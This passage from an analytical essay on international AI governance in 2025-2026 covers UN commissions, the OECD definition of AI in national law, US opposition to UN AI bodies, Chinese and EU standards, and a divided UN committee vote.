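The newest body is a commission of eminent people under the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that also sponsored Maitland's commission on telephones. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, Marc Benioff, co-chair it. Its 44 founding members include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Its stated aims are to strengthen trust in AI, support responsible innovation and spread the benefits to poorer countries.

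Many of the members run companies that sell AI or the equipment it needs. Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, named Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Aidan Gomez of Cohere. It predicted public scepticism, since polls show Americans have little confidence in large technology companies. Salesforce is unusually well placed among the UN bodies because its chief scientist also sits on the scientific panel.

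The union also used this model in 2010, when it and UNESCO created a commission on broadband, co-chaired by Kagame and the Mexican telecoms billionaire Carlos Slim. That commission set targets for cheaper internet access and urged every country to adopt a national broadband plan. Prices fell in the following years, but mobile companies were already expanding and competing, so the commission's effect is as hard to isolate as Maitland's.

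The AI commission first met in Geneva on 8 July 2026. A full report by December would be unusually quick, since even Evans's fast-moving commission on intervention took more than a year. The launch coverage named no serving American or Chinese official among the members. Two members, Huang and Benioff, do have access to President Trump. In October 2025 he called off a deployment of federal agents to San Francisco and named both men among those who had asked him to. Such access helped Arbatov and Brundtland, but Huang and Benioff also have businesses to promote and may prefer to use their influence for that.

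The commissioners have a great advantage over Maitland, who had to ask others for money. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia could pay for data centres or training in poor countries themselves, and would gain customers by doing so. The commission is much less likely to propose rules that would cost its members money. The early list of AI commissioners contains no prominent critic of the industry, whereas the dams commission included a leading opponent of dams.

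## How Washington, Beijing and Brussels receive international advice on AI

At the UN's annual general debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The speeches did not commit any government to following the new panel's findings. International advice can enter national policy only through official channels, which differ between governments. In the United States, it can enter through an agency's rules, a technical standard, an act of Congress or a state law, and the president controls only some of these. In China, it usually passes through a research institute or a standards committee first. The European Union can write it into a single law for 27 countries.

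### How the OECD's definition became law

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has had a more visible effect on AI law than any UN body. In May 2019 its members adopted non-binding principles on AI. The principles defined an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments".

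The first Trump administration supported these principles, and Congress copied the definition almost word for word into a law on AI research that took effect in January 2021. The European Commission used similar language that April in its first draft of the AI Act. But the draft covered only software built with techniques on an attached list, which included ordinary statistical methods.

In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to cover systems that pursue "explicit or implicit objectives" and infer from their input how to produce outputs, including content such as text. The definition therefore fits chatbots, which can pick up objectives that nobody wrote down. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act a month later and used the revised definition with only small changes. The Act's preamble says the definition should follow the work of international organisations.

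The timing, wording and preamble of the EU's AI Act all suggest that it adopted the OECD's definition of AI, though the EU also influenced that definition. Most EU countries belong to the OECD, and its members revised the definition knowing that Brussels was waiting for it. Colorado, California and Texas then used versions of the same text in their own laws. China, which is not an OECD member, endorsed G20 principles in 2019 that drew on the OECD's, but it wrote its own definition for its 2023 rules on generative AI.

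A definition is easy to adopt because it determines which systems a law covers, not what their makers must do. Governments have agreed less on numerical thresholds because no international body had recommended one when they set theirs. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's main duties for developers start at ten times that number, 10²⁶, which President Biden had used in a 2023 order.

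### The White House turns against the UN

The United States used to lead the UN's work on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and more than 120 other countries backed it, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. That July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI*.

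Donald Trump's second administration, which took office in January 2025, did not ask for a vote that August when the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. By the autumn it was voting against UN texts on AI, including a resolution on military AI that resembled one the United States had supported a year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also opposed the resolution. The American delegation said it feared the start of "a global governance regime".

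On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's forty members. The UN General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank.

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Since the panel cannot recommend policies, the objection makes more sense as a worry about how other governments might later use its findings. The Reagan administration had a similar worry about UNESCO.

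The same month, the United States declined to endorse the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts. China, Britain and the European Union endorsed it. The Biden administration had supported work on the first edition. American scientists helped write both editions, much as they have continued to write for the climate panel without their government.

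In June the administration proposed its own international text, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented it at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. He urged governments to treat AI as a source of growth rather than mainly as something to restrict. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries supported the initiative. At the same summit Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, dismissed "the myth of AI global governance". The declaration is not binding either, so the administration evidently accepts soft law that it writes itself.

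Trump went further in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He added that his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice. Earlier that day, Secretary-General Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) argued that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi Jinping. "Isolated" is a little strong, since the US government has more than 20 partners in its own initiative, but few others at the UN shared its view that governments should set no new rules.

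### What American agencies, states and companies still use

A US federal agency that writes a rule must publish a proposal, respond to comments and give reasons that a court can review. It can cite an international report as evidence, as the Environmental Protection Agency did in 2009 with assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Agencies have few opportunities to do this for AI under any president, because Congress has not given any agency general authority over AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the government's centre for testing AI, but it develops standards by consensus and cannot regulate.

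Technical standards enter US policy more easily than other international advice. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies, wherever practical, to use standards from domestic or international voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own. An agency that does otherwise has to explain why. The law applies to buying equipment as well as to regulation.

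In its 2023 guide to managing AI risks, NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. An American organisation provides the subcommittee's secretariat, and many of the subcommittee's experts work for American companies. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House accused international bodies, including the UN and the OECD, of promoting burdensome rules. But standards that companies help to write suit the administration, which wants the private sector to lead. NIST's testing centre has also stayed in the international network of AI testing institutes.

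State legislatures have used international work more openly. Texas, which Republicans control, passed an AI law in 2025 that gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through an internal review while following NIST's guidance or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 law, which legislators later delayed, named the ISO and IEC standard on managing AI systems.

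California's law of September 2025 has the most direct link to an international assessment. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he asked a group of scholars for advice, and their report cited the International AI Safety Report. The new law requires large developers of advanced AI to explain publicly how they use international standards and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The Safety Report gave the scholars an up-to-date summary of the evidence, so they did not have to compile their own. It probably did not create the demand for a law, since legislators had passed the vetoed bill before the report's first full edition appeared.

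These state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He has had less success in Congress, where the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

Some American companies have accepted international commitments that their government has not accepted. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a declaration in Paris with six other companies and the leaders of nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan. The United States and China did not sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the developers' promises, which include disclosing known risks and keeping the means to shut down models under their control. Governments, researchers and companies also agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard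 format, leaving out sensitive findings.

The companies that signed gave up little. They promised to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", and Google and Meta did not sign. The shared format for reporting tests could matter more. If companies and governments adopt it, American officials will be able to use the results whatever the White House thinks of the declaration.

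### The case for a commission in Congress

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to Biden's commerce secretary, wants Congress to create its own commission on AI. She proposed in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) that it report within six months, in time for the new Congress. Its members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts and people from AI companies. They would advise on the government's role, developers' duties, how to share information about risks, and agreements with other countries, including China.

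Baird's main precedent is the overhaul of American intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A task force at the Markle Foundation, which she then led, proposed that agencies share information more freely. The official 9/11 Commission adopted the idea, and Congress made it law. But the attacks had already created a strong demand for change, and Baird is describing the success of her own organisation.

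In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, which reported in 2021. Congress put many of the commission's proposals into defence laws. Most of them aimed to help the United States compete with China through more research, talent and computing power, which members of both parties already wanted. New duties for AI companies would divide Congress much more.

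A commission of Americans could still make international findings on AI easier to use in Washington. In 2001 the National Academy of Sciences checked the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for President Bush, and a congressional commission could do the same with those of the UN's AI panel. It would also address Edward Luck's complaint that international commissions leave out the American legislators whose consent they later need.

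### How advice reaches Beijing

Chinese leaders usually hear about AI from Chinese experts. In April 2025, a professor from Xi'an briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, at a study session on AI. Xi Jinping told the meeting that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency systems.

Several such experts also work with international bodies. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the law professor Zhang Linghan sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the scientific panel. Zeng also advised on the first International AI Safety Report as China's nominee, and Zhang helped write a scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law. Georgy Arbatov played a similar role between the Palme commission and the Soviet leadership in the 1980s. There is no public testimony that a Chinese leader changed a policy because of what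 these experts reported back from international bodies.

Ministries and standards committees turn general aims into detailed requirements. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued rules that require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a document explaining how to pass. It listed 31 kinds of risk and told developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer. Developers could not train on material from a source if more than 5 per cent of that material was illegal or harmful.

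Developers had good reason to treat these figures as binding, since officials decide which services may open to the public. Standing technical committees influence policy in the same way elsewhere, but this committee and its figures are Chinese. The first group of risks on its list concerns violations of "core socialist values", on which no international panel has offered advice.

The same committee published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version gives more attention to the loss of human control over AI and to the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons. The International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out eight months earlier, covers both subjects. But the overlap is weak evidence of copying, because scientists in many countries were discussing the same dangers. The committee presented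 the framework as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, not as a response to any international report.

China has adopted some international work on AI word for word. In November 2024 it issued the ISO and IEC standard on managing AI systems as a voluntary national standard, less than a year after the original was published. Chinese experts had helped write the standard, which does not require companies to accept foreign inspection.

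### Support for UN forums and outside scrutiny

According to the United Nations, China voted for the members of the UN panel, and its delegate asked the panel to make "capacity-building" a core issue. He meant helping poorer countries build and use AI. Many governments share this concern. In 2024, the UN's advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. A forum that includes all of them also gives China more allies than it would find in the G7 or the OECD.

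In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes it as a platform for coordinating policy and building capacity, especially in developing countries. The plan does not include inspectors. China repeated its support for UN-centred rules in the Xiong'an Vision, a statement published in October 2026.

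International advice on AI does not require Chinese companies to show outsiders how they train or test their systems. Members of the UN panel may not demand data from developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. China has its own group of AI safety institutions, founded in 2025, but remains outside the international testing network. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. There it could influence the design of any oversight and would have a veto in the Security Council.

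Foreigners can examine some Chinese systems without Beijing's permission, because several Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. NIST's AI centre tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and reported that attackers could hijack them more easily than American ones. Such tests show how a finished model behaves, but not what the developer knew before releasing it or what more powerful systems the developer is keeping private.

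### Brussels writes its own code and standards

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "general-purpose" models, such as those behind chatbots, but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the code in July 2025. It lists four dangers that developers of the most advanced models should assess in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

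Some of the people who wrote the code also wrote the international reports. Yoshua Bengio led the code's work on technical ways to reduce risk while he chaired the International AI Safety Report, and one of his deputies on the code, Daniel Privitera, was a lead writer of that report. Marietje Schaake, who led the part on how companies should organise their risk management, had sat on the UN's advisory body and on the cyberspace commission behind the phrase "public core".

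The Commission thus got authors who already knew the international evidence. The reports' own contribution is less clear. Bengio would have brought much the same views to Brussels even if no government had sponsored a safety report, although leading one gave him a better claim to speak for other scientists.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they obey the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in the summer of 2025. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law. No Chinese company was among the first signatories. Access to European customers gives AI companies a reason to follow rules that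 the White House dislikes, much as American meat companies gave up ractopamine to sell pork to China.

European technical standards are meant to serve the same purpose for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and expected them by April 2025.

China had copied the international standard on managing AI systems, but the European drafters could not. That standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own goals, whereas the EU's AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. The drafters began a separate European standard, which took longer, and much of their other work also ran late.

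In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The Commission's official reason was that companies could not prepare without the standards, which were not ready. European businesses and the Trump administration were also putting pressure on the Commission, and many of its officials had come to fear that regulation was holding Europe back. The missing standards gave the Commission a practical reason to do what these critics wanted. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

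### A declaration without Washington or Beijing

On 21 September 2026, the day before Trump's speech, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a declaration on the most advanced AI systems (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

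News reports gave different numbers of signatories, partly because some counted people and others counted countries. The original text has 22 names. Twenty-one are from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and the other is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The declaration stayed open for others to join, and by the next day Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The declaration is not a UN document, and no UN body has voted on it.

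The American refusal followed from Trump's position. China's refusal is more informative, because the proposed institution would "enable verification", and China's support for UN forums has never extended to that. But China may also have objected to how the declaration was produced. Finland and Norway had drafted it outside the UN and gathered support mainly in Europe, so China could stay out without rejecting oversight in principle. An offer negotiated at the UN would be a better test of what China would accept.

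The European Union was less united than von der Leyen's signature suggests, as only eight of its 27 member states were on the original list. France was not among them, though it signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. The text commits its supporters only to explore the idea of an institution. It does not specify who would pay for one, what it would inspect or what would happen to a country that refused.

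### The vote of November 2026

Russia submitted a different draft to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. Kommersant reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI for development. It also addresses support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and says that human rights must be protected throughout an AI system's life.

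In late November the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes these figures to the UN's press release; Kommersant reported 42 abstentions. Fewer than half of the participating countries voted in favour, whereas the American resolution of 2024 passed without a vote. The full General Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

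The United States objected that Russia's draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, opposed the draft, saying it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. Russia denied that the draft would duplicate existing work.

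EconoTimes' account of the debate does not include China's vote. The draft closely matches China's requests for a central UN role and more attention to development, and it contains nothing about verification.

The vote does not reliably show which governments want oversight of AI. Norway, which had led the September declaration, voted against the Russian draft, and Canada and Australia, which had signed the declaration, objected to the draft. North Korea co-sponsored it, although a year earlier it had joined the United States and Russia in opposing a resolution on military AI. Practical concerns decided several votes. Mexico voted in favour but asked other members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.
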